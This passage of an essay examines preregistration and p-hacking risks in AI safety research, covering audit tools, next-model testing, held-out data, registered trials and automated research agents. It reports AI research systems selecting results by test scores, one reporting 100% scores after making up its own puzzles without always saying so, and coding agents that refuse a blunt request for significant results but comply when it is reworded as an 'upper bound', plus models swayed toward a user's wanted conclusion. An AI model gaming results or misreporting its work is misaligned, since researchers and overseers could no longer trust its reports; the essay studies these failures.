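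Cummins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented diabetes trial. The researchers registered the average change in a blood-sugar measure as their primary outcome, but the paper reports the proportion of patients who got below a certain level. RegCheck flags this switch, along with a kidney-function limit that changed from 30 to 45, which a reviewer could easily miss, and a sample of 212 patients instead of the planned 300. The paper attributes the smaller sample to slow recruitment, which may be defensible, and the tool leaves that judgement to the reviewer. When it can't find a registered secondary outcome in the paper, it returns "insufficient evidence", since the result might be in a supplement.

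Nobody has published a measured accuracy for RegCheck. Cummins and colleagues have the impression that it is generally very accurate and report that it has caught changes they missed, but they accept that this is no substitute for the formal evaluation now under way. The error rate matters because the tool checks each paper on many items, 11 in the case of clinical trials. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the items on which a paper matched its plan, and its errors were independent, 43% of trial papers that matched on all 11 would get at least one false alarm.

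The errors made by human checkers provide a rough standard for comparison. Goldacre and colleagues know of two errors among the 756 discrepancies they reported. Claesen and colleagues changed 14 of their 162 judgements (9%) after hearing from the papers' authors. Both figures include only mistakes that somebody noticed, but the gap suggests that a trial's list of outcomes is much easier to check than a psychologist's analysis plan. AI safety plans will probably be more like the psychologists' plans.

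Because experts disagree about what counts as a deviation, Cummins and colleagues intend to test whether RegCheck agrees with people as often as people agree with one another. They will also plant known inconsistencies in artificial papers and count how many it detects. The second test would be easy to adapt for AI safety: someone could take a real plan and paper, change the rule for refusals or the version of the judge in one of them, and check whether RegCheck detects the change.

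A tool like RegCheck can't make up for a bad plan. The plan for the monitoring experiment is so vague that the tool probably wouldn't flag any of the 12 analyses. It could also fail to detect that a plan was written after the results. In the diabetes example, the registry entry and the paper both give March 2021 as the start of recruitment, so RegCheck finds no deviation. The reviewer would still have to look up when the researchers submitted the entry.

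## Whether a plan can bind when the experiment takes minutes

Checking the plan's date works for a diabetes trial because nobody can have its results before recruiting patients. The deception experiment uses models that are already available, and it is quick and cheap enough that a team could run it on Monday, write the plan on Tuesday, and run it again on Wednesday for the record. The plan's time stamp wouldn't show that the team had already seen Monday's results.

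*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (Lu, 2026) describes using an AI agent to test whether ideas from physics could help compress language models. The agent committed its predictions to a public repository, then ran two pilot experiments and wrote both verdicts within about 15 minutes. Lu had also designed software to block the publication of any study without an earlier plan, but later found that it wasn't connected, with no evidence that it ever had been. "The timestamp is a record, not a gate," Lu writes. There is no particular reason to suspect a secret search for favourable results before the predictions were registered, since 17 of the programme's 18 completed studies were negative. But the record can't rule one out, because both pilots used models that had been public for years.

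*Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a study of whether models act on their own moral judgments, marks at least eight changes to its plan as made "before any model data". *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports to the second when its researchers froze a plan and includes a hash, but their repository isn't public. These good habits make it harder to change a plan later without anyone noticing, but readers still have to take the researchers' word for what happened before the plan.

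### What a private search could find

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger et al., 2025) measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing among models and prompts. Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts. For example, they might ask a model which sentences in British party manifestos are economically right-wing, then test whether Conservative manifestos contain more of them than Labour ones. Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and at least five prompts per task. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared each conclusion with the one from human labels.

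In 94.4% of the cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. In 98.1% of the cases where the labels did show a difference, at least one combination missed it, and in 68.3% at least one reversed it. Even with only the seven best models, 69.7% of the hypotheses had at least one combination that produced a false positive.

The 94.4% is less surprising than it sounds. Eighteen models and five prompts give 90 attempts, and 90 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. A more worrying result is that a single prompt with GPT-4o, one of the best models in the study, would have given a false positive 26% of the time. In some of those cases, the result from human labels probably only just missed significance. When Baumann and colleagues averaged the rate of false positives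 with the rate of missed or reversed effects, the result ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest.

The judge in the deception experiment also labels texts, so the same problem arises there, and high accuracy doesn't solve it. In one task, a model scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure but still led to the wrong conclusion half the time, presumably because its mistakes were spread unevenly between the groups being compared. The invented registration accepts a judge that agrees with people on 90 of 100 conversations, which now looks too lenient. The team should also check that the judge makes similar mistakes on the trained and untrained copies.

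Baumann and colleagues, like Vaccaro, recommend registering every model, prompt and setting, and reporting all the results. That would stop researchers from picking the best of 90 combinations afterwards, but they could still try the combinations and pick the best one before registering.

### Registering for a model that isn't out yet

Thomas and colleagues propose running the deciding test on a model released after the plan is registered, so that nobody could have tried it beforehand. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, then register it along with a rule for which future models are eligible. They then run the registered procedure on the first eligible model to be released. The rule might specify particular model families, a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score and a limit on unusable answers. It has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new model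 qualifies.

The idea works only if a manipulation that succeeds on one model often fails on the next. To measure how often this happens, Thomas and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. They tried 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some configurations hinted at the desired answer, for example by telling the model that polished writing could be a sign of AI. Others changed the temperature or presented ten items at once.

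| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the model | Did a person or an AI write this review? | On which of two consecutive days did this person eat fewer calories? |
| Material | 100 conference reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available | 100 pairs of days from a diet app, with no intervention between them |
| True answer | AI wrote 0% | The second day, about 50% of the time |
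| Counts as a successful manipulation | At least 3% labelled "AI" | At least 53% labelled "second day" |
| Successful manipulations | 23 | 44 |
| Of these, failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

They call the percentages in the second-last row the mitigation rate:

$$\text{mitigation rate} = \frac{\text{manipulations that worked on one model but failed on the next}}{\text{manipulations that worked on one model and had a next model to try}}$$

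If a model gave too few usable answers, they moved on to the one after it.

Most of these results came from models that were already available. Thomas and colleagues registered the procedure on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven manipulations that had worked on GPT 5.4, the last model before the registration, six failed on Grok 4.20. That is encouraging, but the same kind of confidence interval for six out of seven extends from 49% to 97%, and all seven cases involve the same pair of models.

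The mitigation rate also needs a baseline. In the food-diary task, the manipulations worked in 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration, or 24%. Manipulations that worked on one model worked on the next 27% of the time, hardly more often. Many of the 44 successes may therefore have been luck. A fair coin tossed 100 times comes up heads at least 53 times in 31% of cases. As Thomas and colleagues say, statistical significance would require 59%, which only two of the 44 reached. In the review task, manipulations worked in 12% of usable combinations but carried over to the next model 26% of the time. That suggests some do transfer, although 23 cases are too few to be sure.

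Testing on the next model gives partial protection. Suppose a team can always find a configuration that makes a useless training method pass on current models. A pass on those models then leaves the probability that the method works at 20%. If 27% of those configurations also pass on the next model, and methods that work still pass four times in five, a pass on the next model raises the probability to 43%. A single honest test would raise it to 80%. A proper significance test would probably block more of the false successes than the 53% threshold did.

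Thomas and colleagues also checked some obvious ways around the protocol. The mitigation rate stayed at 60% or more when the researcher registered the most promising configuration instead of a random one, and at 50% or more when only one company's models were eligible, though that left few cases. To check that the protocol didn't hide real effects, they resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. When one model detected an effect, the next model detected it about as often as the same model did in a repeat test.

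Using a newer model without committing in advance wouldn't have been enough. Four of the six models released after the registration were open to at least one of the 11 manipulations, so a researcher who waited and then searched would probably have found one. Someone who registered on a random day during the period studied would have waited a median of only ten days for a newer model.

### Claims the next model can't settle

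Some manipulations will transfer to other models because they don't depend on a quirk of one model. A rule that counts refusals as honest, or a judge that misses misleading omissions, will probably make the training method look better than it is on almost any model. The next-model protocol helps catch a prompt that happened to suit one model, but a reviewer is needed to catch a biased scoring rule.

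A failure to replicate on the next model is also harder to interpret in safety research. In both tasks above, the truth didn't depend on the model. For example, a person wrote the review in 2020 regardless of Grok's answer. The deception experiment measures the model's own behaviour, so if the training reduces deception in Model A but not in the next model, the first result may have been a product of p-hacking, or the two models may really differ. The check on real effects can't help distinguish these explanations, because it used effects that were the same for every model.

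The protocol doesn't suit claims about one particular model. A company that says its new model is safe to release can't support the claim by testing a different model later. It could have registered the test before training the new model, but outsiders would have to trust its account of when it trained the model.

People may already have access to an unreleased model, because a developer may use it internally for months and let outside partners try it. A team preregistering a test on the next model to be released should therefore exclude models from any developer that employs the team or gives it early access. A team testing a training method may also have to wait much longer than ten days, because it usually needs a model whose weights it can modify, which rules out most of the models in Thomas and colleagues' study.

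A team that can't wait could work through existing models one at a time. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of arithmetic errors, did this with five models over about two weeks. The researchers froze a plan for each model before its final test, and used what they learned from earlier models to set thresholds for later ones. Repeating the test on five models makes it harder to pass by luck. But all five were already available, so this approach also depends on the researchers not having looked at the results before freezing each plan.

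### Held-out data

Machine learning researchers already have a safeguard against fooling themselves. They fit a model to one set of examples, compare versions of it on a second, and measure the best version's performance on a third that neither they nor the model have seen. They are supposed to use this held-out set only once.

Hofman and colleagues proposed adding two registrations to this routine. Before training, researchers record what they want to predict, how they will build the test set and how they will measure success. Before testing, they record the finished model, any changes to the first plan, and whether they have already looked at the test data. The first registration matters because a researcher can make a problem look easy without using the test data. In earlier work, some of the same researchers predicted how widely social media posts would spread. A model that predicted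 only whether a post would get at least ten reposts was right almost 100% of the time, mainly because few posts did. When the task was to predict the number of reposts, the model explained only about 35% of the variation.

Six doctoral students tried the preregistration forms, with 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from a survey. They often needed reminding to commit to details such as how they would handle missing answers. One decided during training that a different method would be better, but kept to the registered one. When asked what they would do if their model did badly on the test data, three described changing it and testing again, which would make the final score too optimistic if they didn't disclose it.

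Six students are too few to show how common this is, but half of them had missed the point of the plan just after filling it in. The organisers also helped keep them honest by withholding the test data until the final stage. Outside such an exercise, a researcher usually has the whole data set from the start. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a post about the work she co-wrote with Hofman, Jessica Hullman concedes that "it's still an honor system".

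Held-out data is a much stronger safeguard when somebody else keeps it. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models give hazardous answers, has 12,000 confidential prompts for official grading and another 12,000 for practice, a tenth of which are public. Researchers who hold back their own data can easily make it less useful by testing on it repeatedly. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) drew on those public prompts and set aside 200 from two benchmarks as a test set, but reports that the team had already evaluated earlier runs on the same 200.

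Reusing a test set may do less damage than expected. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell on the new images, probably only because they were slightly harder, but each percentage point gained on the old test became more than a point on the new one, so the progress was real. However, *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that a benchmark that reports scores on more criteria can need a far larger test set to stay reliable through repeated use.

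Keeping test questions secret also doesn't stop a developer from choosing which of its scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants get independent scores, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above the variants' true level.

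A behavioural experiment often has no held-out data at all. A researcher can lock away part of a fixed collection of labelled pictures, but the deception team writes its own scenarios and scoring rule. It could set aside 240 of its 480 scenarios, but if it chose the wording because it produced a large gap, the other 240 would have the same wording and probably the same gap. To be a real test, the held-out scenarios would have to come from people who hadn't seen the team's results, and preferably with their own scoring rule. (Thomas and colleagues' method amounts to holding out a model instead of the questions.)

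### When ordinary registration is enough

Baumann and colleagues note that researchers could also manipulate human labels, by choosing which annotators to hire or what to tell them, but think the cost and logistics make this impractical on a large scale. Suppose three people each spend three minutes on every conversation in the deception experiment. One run takes 72 hours of work and costs $1,800 at $25 an hour, so 20 secret variants would cost $36,000. That would stop most doctoral students but not an AI company, which might worry more that grading every variant would leave contracts, invoices and people who remembered the work.

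As with clinical trials, ordinary registration works best when a secret trial run would be expensive or somebody else would know about it.

| Safety experiment | What a secret trial run would take | When a plan would have to be filed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a released model | Minutes and a few dollars | Before the model's release |
| Training a small open model with and without a safety method | Perhaps a few days of computing | Before training, though outsiders could rarely check |
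| Training a very large model both ways | A large budget and many staff | Before training |
| Testing whether a chatbot helps volunteers plan something dangerous | Several hundred people and ethical approval | Before recruitment, which an ethics committee could confirm |
| Outside testing of an unreleased model | Access from the developer | Before access begins, which the developer could confirm |

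The deadline for filing a plan is easy to get wrong for large training runs. Training two versions of a large model might cost millions of dollars, but testing them for deception afterward costs no more than testing any other model. A plan filed after training but before the official test is therefore no better protected against earlier testing than a plan for the cheapest experiment in the table. Developers also save copies of a model during training, so they could start testing before training ends.

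Outside testing may be the most practical case for ordinary registration, because the testers can't run anything until the developer gives them access. They could publish a hash of their plan the day before, and the developer's access logs would show that they hadn't started testing earlier. The same control over access could hold AI agents to a plan. But the developer already had the model, so if it chose the tests, it could have picked ones it knew the model would pass.

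## What registered studies of AI risk have shown so far

Nobody seems to have counted how often AI safety researchers register their studies. The clearest examples either recruit volunteers, which makes a secret trial run expensive, or audit papers that other people have published. Registered work on interpretability, which investigates how models work internally, is harder to find. One exception is the study of arithmetic errors that fixed a plan in advance for each of five models. Interpretability researchers often don't know what they are looking for until they find it, so much of their work is exploratory. AI companies do know what they are looking for when they test a model before release, but public plans for those tests seem to be rare or nonexistent.

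### Ten papers and 100,000 scores

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of conduct called ECAISA. The code has eight principles and a scoring sheet that journals, funders and laboratories could use to grade how well a paper documents a safety claim. It sets a higher standard of evidence where a failure would do more harm, and allows four levels of disclosure for hazardous or confidential work. A high score would certify only that outsiders can check the claim, not that the AI system is safe.

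Navaie registered a study to find out how far current research falls short. The plan is for two people to code each of at least 30 alignment papers, but the results so far come from a pilot of ten papers that Navaie coded alone.

| What the paper had to do | Papers that did it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Report worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17% to 69% |
| Meet the standard for transparency | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
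| Cite independent verification of its central claim | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Discuss the remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| Meet the standard for complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |

Navaie argues that even the upper limit of 28% shows independent verification can't be common, but 28% would be more than one paper in four. Only one person coded the papers, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. To count as verified, a paper had to cite a replication, audit or outside attack on its own central claim, but other teams usually do that work after the paper has come out. Searching for later replications would be fairer. The ten pilot papers will also count towards the full sample, so Navaie will already have seen up to a third of the results.

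None of the five questions is about whether the researchers registered their study. Adding one would take very little effort and give the field its first rough figure for how common registration is.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) studied reporting on a much larger scale, building a public platform that converts more than 100,000 published test scores for 5,816 models into standard records. They started with a preregistered review of 52 papers on how to evaluate AI and used its recommendations to draw up a reporting framework, which includes preregistration of an evaluation's design. The platform, however, leaves commitments made before a test to separate preregistration systems. Reuel and colleagues wanted to include only information that developers were likely to have published, because they thought asking for anything else would put people off. They are probably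 right, but someone comparing two scores may have to look elsewhere to find out whether either developer chose the test in advance.

Developers often leave out even basic information when they report benchmark results. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the published results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or prompt format. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the platform's 5% threshold about half the time. A registration would have to give the test settings in advance, so a company that doesn't publish them even afterwards is far from meeting that requirement.

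### 153 novices and one main outcome

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to learn techniques for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used low-risk materials, and their only training was in safety and, for four hours, in how to use language models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

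The registered primary outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with language models succeeded at all three, as did five people without them. The table shows this result alongside some others the team could have emphasised. The p-values come from tests of whether the models helped.

| Result | Status | With models | Internet only | p |
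|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Primary outcome | 5.2% | 6.6% | .759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | Secondary outcome | 68.8% | 55.3% | .059 |
| Growing cells, only people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | Supporting analysis | 79.7% | 62.5% | .025 |
| Time taken to succeed at growing cells | Planned as exploratory | About six days less | | .02 |
| Success at a typical task | Devised after the results | 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) | | |

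Without a registered primary outcome, Hong and colleagues could have announced that AI significantly improves novices' ability to grow human cells. Readers could not have known that this was one of four secondary outcomes, or that the result was not significant when the analysis included all participants. If the models had made no difference and the four outcomes were independent, there would still have been a 19% chance of at least one significant result. The team chose not to correct for multiple comparisons, reasoning that each task tests a separate skill.

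The abstract gives the primary outcome first and labels the estimate of 1.42 as post hoc. But the discussion says that access to language models "did improve" performance at growing cells, which is a stronger claim than a p-value of .059 for the planned comparison of success rates can support. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the public summary from Active Site, which ran the trial, reports that the group with models did better at 16 of 17 steps, while the paper counts 21 of 22. The steps aren't independent, so both counts are weaker evidence than they appear. Someone who never starts a task fails every step in it, so a few people who gave up early could affect most of the count.

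Hong and colleagues registered the trial before participants began, then registered a fuller analysis plan after they had started. The team disclosed several changes in the paper. It replaced the planned statistical test, which works badly when few people succeed, with Fisher's exact test. A more awkward change came after the trial ended, when the team cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original figure. It explained that participants had received too little material to reach the old threshold, and it based the new one on what its own staff could achieve.

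When the threshold for a primary outcome was lowered, the people analysing the data still didn't know which participants had used language models, so they couldn't have chosen a threshold to favour either group. Blinding of this kind is a useful addition to a dated plan, because lowering a threshold at that stage would normally be alarming.

### A failed test is not a safe model

An AI company also can't cite the primary outcome as proof that language models don't help novices make viruses. The success rate was 5.2% in the group with models and 6.6% in the internet group, but the trial was too small to show that models don't help. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and chose the number of participants accordingly. They estimate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The confidence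 interval for the primary outcome runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

If 6.6% of novices succeed without models, a trial would need about 500 people, 250 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 13.2%. Readers could see from the registration which comparison mattered most, but registration couldn't make up for the trial having about 350 fewer people than it needed.

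The result was still informative because other people had recorded predictions before they knew it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts from 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with models as well. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. Without these forecasts, hindsight bias could easily have made the result seem unsurprising. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), calls the registered predictions a very useful reference point.

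Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters whether the result changed their estimate of the risk of a human-caused catastrophic outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters said their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if, in a repeat of the trial, 25% succeeded with models and 5% without. Recording this in advance is useful because people who dislike a result could otherwise dismiss the experiment as irrelevant, though it doesn't make the 0.7% estimate correct.

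### What the persuasion studies registered

A larger set of registered experiments tested whether AI can change people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, registered each of their four studies before collecting its data, and also registered the tournament they used to find persuasive members of the public. In the first three studies, people rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, four of whom were world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

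Readers can check several of the registered commitments against the paper. The plan set a target of about 1,000 conversations for each group of human persuaders, and the final counts were between 975 and 1,108. The plan also specified the statistical model and the rules for excluding participants, and an appendix lists the departures from the plan. These checks matter more than usual because the UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow the team to release most of the transcripts, so outsiders can reanalyse the scores but can't read all the conversations behind them.

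In the fourth study, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The registered comparison was the difference in donations between the AI and the canvassers, and the AI raised 14.7 pence more per person. The abstract instead says that the AI was more than three times as effective, since it raised donations by 21.3 pence over a neutral conversation and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. That ratio is much less certain than the difference, because the canvassers' confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the difference stayed at 14.7 pence, the AI could be from 2.3 to 11 times as effective.

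Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by supplying more information. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of checkable claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, but this is only a correlation, and the methods section doesn't list it among the registered analyses. A randomised comparison in the second study is better evidence. When the team made the AI write at human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. This doesn't show that the number of claims was responsible, because shorter and slower messages also differ in other ways.

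The team contacted participants again in September 2026 and says it hadn't registered this follow-up. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. For concerns about AI and elections, these figures probably matter more than the immediate ones. The team analysed them with the models it had registered for the original studies, which left it less freedom than usual, but it could still choose whether and when to follow up.

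### Predictions that could hardly fail

Experiments like these can be out of date by the time anyone reads them. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They measured how far each paper's models were behind the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using a capability index on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

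Gringras and Salahshoor registered the hypothesis that the typical paper lags behind the frontier, and it passed. It was almost certain to pass, because a paper can't test a public model that is better than the best public model, so the median gap could be zero only if about half of all papers had used the best one. A second hypothesis, that researchers test weaker versions when a stronger one from the same family is available, also passed. It has a similar problem, which they acknowledge, because the analysis included only papers for which a stronger version existed. They also report that a third hypothesis, about an asymmetry between favourable and unfavourable claims, didn't pass.

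The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave the date of testing, so the researchers had to estimate it for most papers. Among the 746 that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure. The work in those papers may have been unusually careful in other ways too, so neither figure is clearly right.

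The timing of the registration is another weakness. The introduction says that Gringras and Salahshoor registered the study before posting the paper online, but not whether they registered it before analysing the records. They also registered a decision not to name any paper as a bad example. That was considerate, but readers who want to check the audit's judgements have to look papers up one at a time in an online tool.

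Hong and colleagues put "Mid-2025" in their title, which avoids the fault the audit found in many abstracts. According to METR, four new frontier models came out during the trial, and the whole project cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The co-author writing for METR proposes running such trials about every six months. If the next trial registers the same three tasks, but with the lower virus threshold, readers will be able to compare its result with the first. The forecasters' median prediction is that 7% of participants with language models would succeed in a 2026 repeat.

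## How automated researchers select what they report

An automated researcher is an AI system that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and writes up the results with little human direction. It can finish a small machine learning study in hours and start another immediately, whereas the virus trial took four people more than a year. Most of what it produces will never reach a reader. Developers may program the software to select what does, or a user may ask for a particular result.

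### Five attempts and one paper

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for faults in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They ran both in 2025 with the systems' usual language models, except that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the code for The AI Scientist. They invented a puzzle so that the answers would not be in either system's training data. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule accepts or rejects. The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to research ways of training a model to predict which rows the rule accepts.

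One fault Luo and colleagues tested for was choosing easy tests. Each system had to pick four of 20 puzzle sets. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of its runs, regardless of difficulty. The AI Scientist spread its choices evenly across five levels of difficulty. When the researchers also showed it the best existing score on each set, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18% to 47%.

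To find out whether the systems peeked at the test data during training, Luo and colleagues secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test items the wrong label. Even a model that had learned the rule perfectly should then have scored only about 80% or 70%. They found no peeking. But The AI Scientist reported a score of 100% in three of its 20 runs, after making up its own puzzles or using only some of the ones provided, and its papers didn't always mention this. (Agent Laboratory was probably too weak for the check to reveal much. Seven of its 20 runs scored below 54% on a puzzle with two possible answers.)

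Luo and colleagues also found no sign that either system chose between two equally good measures by which one gave the better result. Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order in which the instructions listed them. The AI Scientist sometimes reported another measure altogether, which is still outcome switching, though apparently not done to make the results look better.

Both systems selected results by their test scores. Each one makes several attempts at a project, and a scoring step picks the best to develop or report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five attempts that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. A system that chose by training and validation scores, as machine learning researchers are supposed to, would have made the same choices as before.

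| Attempt the system chose | Agent Laboratory, real scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, real scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| One of the middle three | 20.5% | 46.5% | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

The reversed scores are somewhat artificial, and an experienced researcher might also distrust a model that did well in validation and terribly in the final test. The experiment therefore shows that test scores influence the choice, but it doesn't measure how much this inflates published results, which depends on the size of the test. If five equally good models each score about 80% on 10,000 items, and their errors are independent, the highest score will on average be only about half a percentage point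 too high. The deception experiment has only 240 conversations per copy, so if five useless versions of the training all left the model lying 30% of the time, the best would on average appear to lie about 26.6% of the time.

A more capable language model wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the software gives the test scores to the step that makes the choice. To fix it, the developers would have to withhold the scores from that step.

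### What an auditor can see in the logs

A reader of the finished paper is unlikely to notice any of these faults. Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each of the four faults, half with the fault and half without, and asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to tell them apart. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the code and the logs of everything the system had done.

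With the logs and code, the auditor caught 67% of cases of selective reporting, the fault closest to p-hacking, up from 32% without them. Its false alarm rate hardly changed, going from 25% to 27%. The auditor received the logs and code together, so it is unclear which helped more. Some of the faults were also artificial. For instance, the systems rarely or never leaked test data by themselves, so Luo and colleagues inserted leaks into the code and altered the logs to match.

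An accuracy of 74% is better than guessing but still poor. Across all four faults, the auditor with full access caught 78% of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one project in ten had a fault, only 22% of the projects it flagged would be faulty. A newer model would probably do better with the logs, but it would still struggle with the paper alone, since no auditor can count failed attempts that a paper doesn't mention.

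### Asking for a significant result

Users can also ask agents to report selectively. In 2026 Asher and colleagues gave two coding agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, the data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. Their instructions put increasing pressure on the agents to find an effect. According to *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary instructions and refused a direct request for significant results, calling it scientific misconduct.

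Despite the earlier refusal, both agents complied when Asher and colleagues made the request more politely. They asked for an "upper-bound" estimate, which the agents were to find by exploring alternative approaches and reporting the most significant one. Both agents wrote programs that looped through the alternatives. This wording and the study's size, 640 sessions, come from the description of a statistics package on PyPI, an index of Python software. Balani and Panda add that the results were more inflated where the study design left more choices open.

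Asking for an upper bound is legitimate, and a multiverse analysis also shows the largest estimate that any reasonable analysis produces. But the number is misleading if the user reports it in a paper without calling it an upper bound, which the agent can't prevent. Refusing blunt requests for a flattering result is therefore only a weak safeguard, since users can learn to ask for an upper bound instead.

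The PyPI page also gives an example of such a search on data with no effect. The package ran 1,000 of 25,920 defensible specifications, and the best had a p-value of .001. It then repeated the search on 200 more data sets with no effect and found a result at least that significant in 64% of them, so a p-value that would be impressive from a single planned test is ordinary for this search.

### Talking a model out of a real effect

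Asher and colleagues used studies with null results, so their agents could err only by reporting effects that weren't there. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested whether a user could also get agents to report no effect when there was one. They invented price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged with others. In the merged hospitals, prices gradually rose by 7% to 10% in three departments and were unaffected in the other three. The true average rise by the end was about 4.2%, but a competent analysis that averaged over the whole period would find only about 2%.

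Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI analysed the data. In some prompts, the user's stated goal was to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In others, it was to show that they do, or to show that they don't. The models also analysed a copy of the data relabelled as shop revenue, and produced 2,160 responses in total.

The models that were most accurate with the neutral prompt were often the easiest to sway. When the user wanted to show no rise, the estimates from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 fell sharply towards zero. Newer models tended to be both more accurate and less stable. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can analyse the data in more ways, and is better at inferring what a user wants, has more opportunity to produce that result.

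Part of this trade-off may come from the measure of stability, which was the fall in the estimate as a share of the neutral estimate. If a model reports 2% with the neutral prompt and 0.5% under pressure, its estimate has fallen by three quarters. A model that wrongly finds no effect with either prompt counts as perfectly stable, because its estimate was already zero. Even so, a user who picks the most accurate model on a benchmark can't assume it will also be the hardest to influence.

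GPT-5.2 gave in here, even though the closely related GPT-5.2 Codex resisted in the study by Asher and colleagues. The prompts and software differed, but the data may also matter. A reasonable-looking average can easily dilute an effect that builds up slowly in half of the departments, whereas finding an effect in null data takes a deliberate search.

Balani and Panda's own experiment also supports this. They gave a language model summaries of invented results, with instructions that ranged from neutral to strongly slanted, either toward brutal criticism or toward finding something positive. When the effect was real and the instructions were brutally critical, 29 of 30 responses wrongly cast doubt on it, compared with none of 30 under neutral instructions. Only five of all 480 responses made a result sound better than the data justified. Even when the model was told to look hard for a positive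 signal in a study too small to support a conclusion, it overstated the case for no effect in all 30 responses.

This evidence is weaker than it appears from the percentages. The model saw only a table of results, so it couldn't search for a better analysis. Another language model judged the responses, and its labels don't always make sense. It marked all 30 of the brutally critical responses to the real effect as differing only in tone, even though it said 29 of them had reached the wrong conclusion. But if the pattern holds, the greater danger for AI safety may be a developer who asks an agent to criticize evidence that the developer's own model deceives people. The agent would have no reason to see a request for criticism as misconduct.

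### The same estimates with a different verdict

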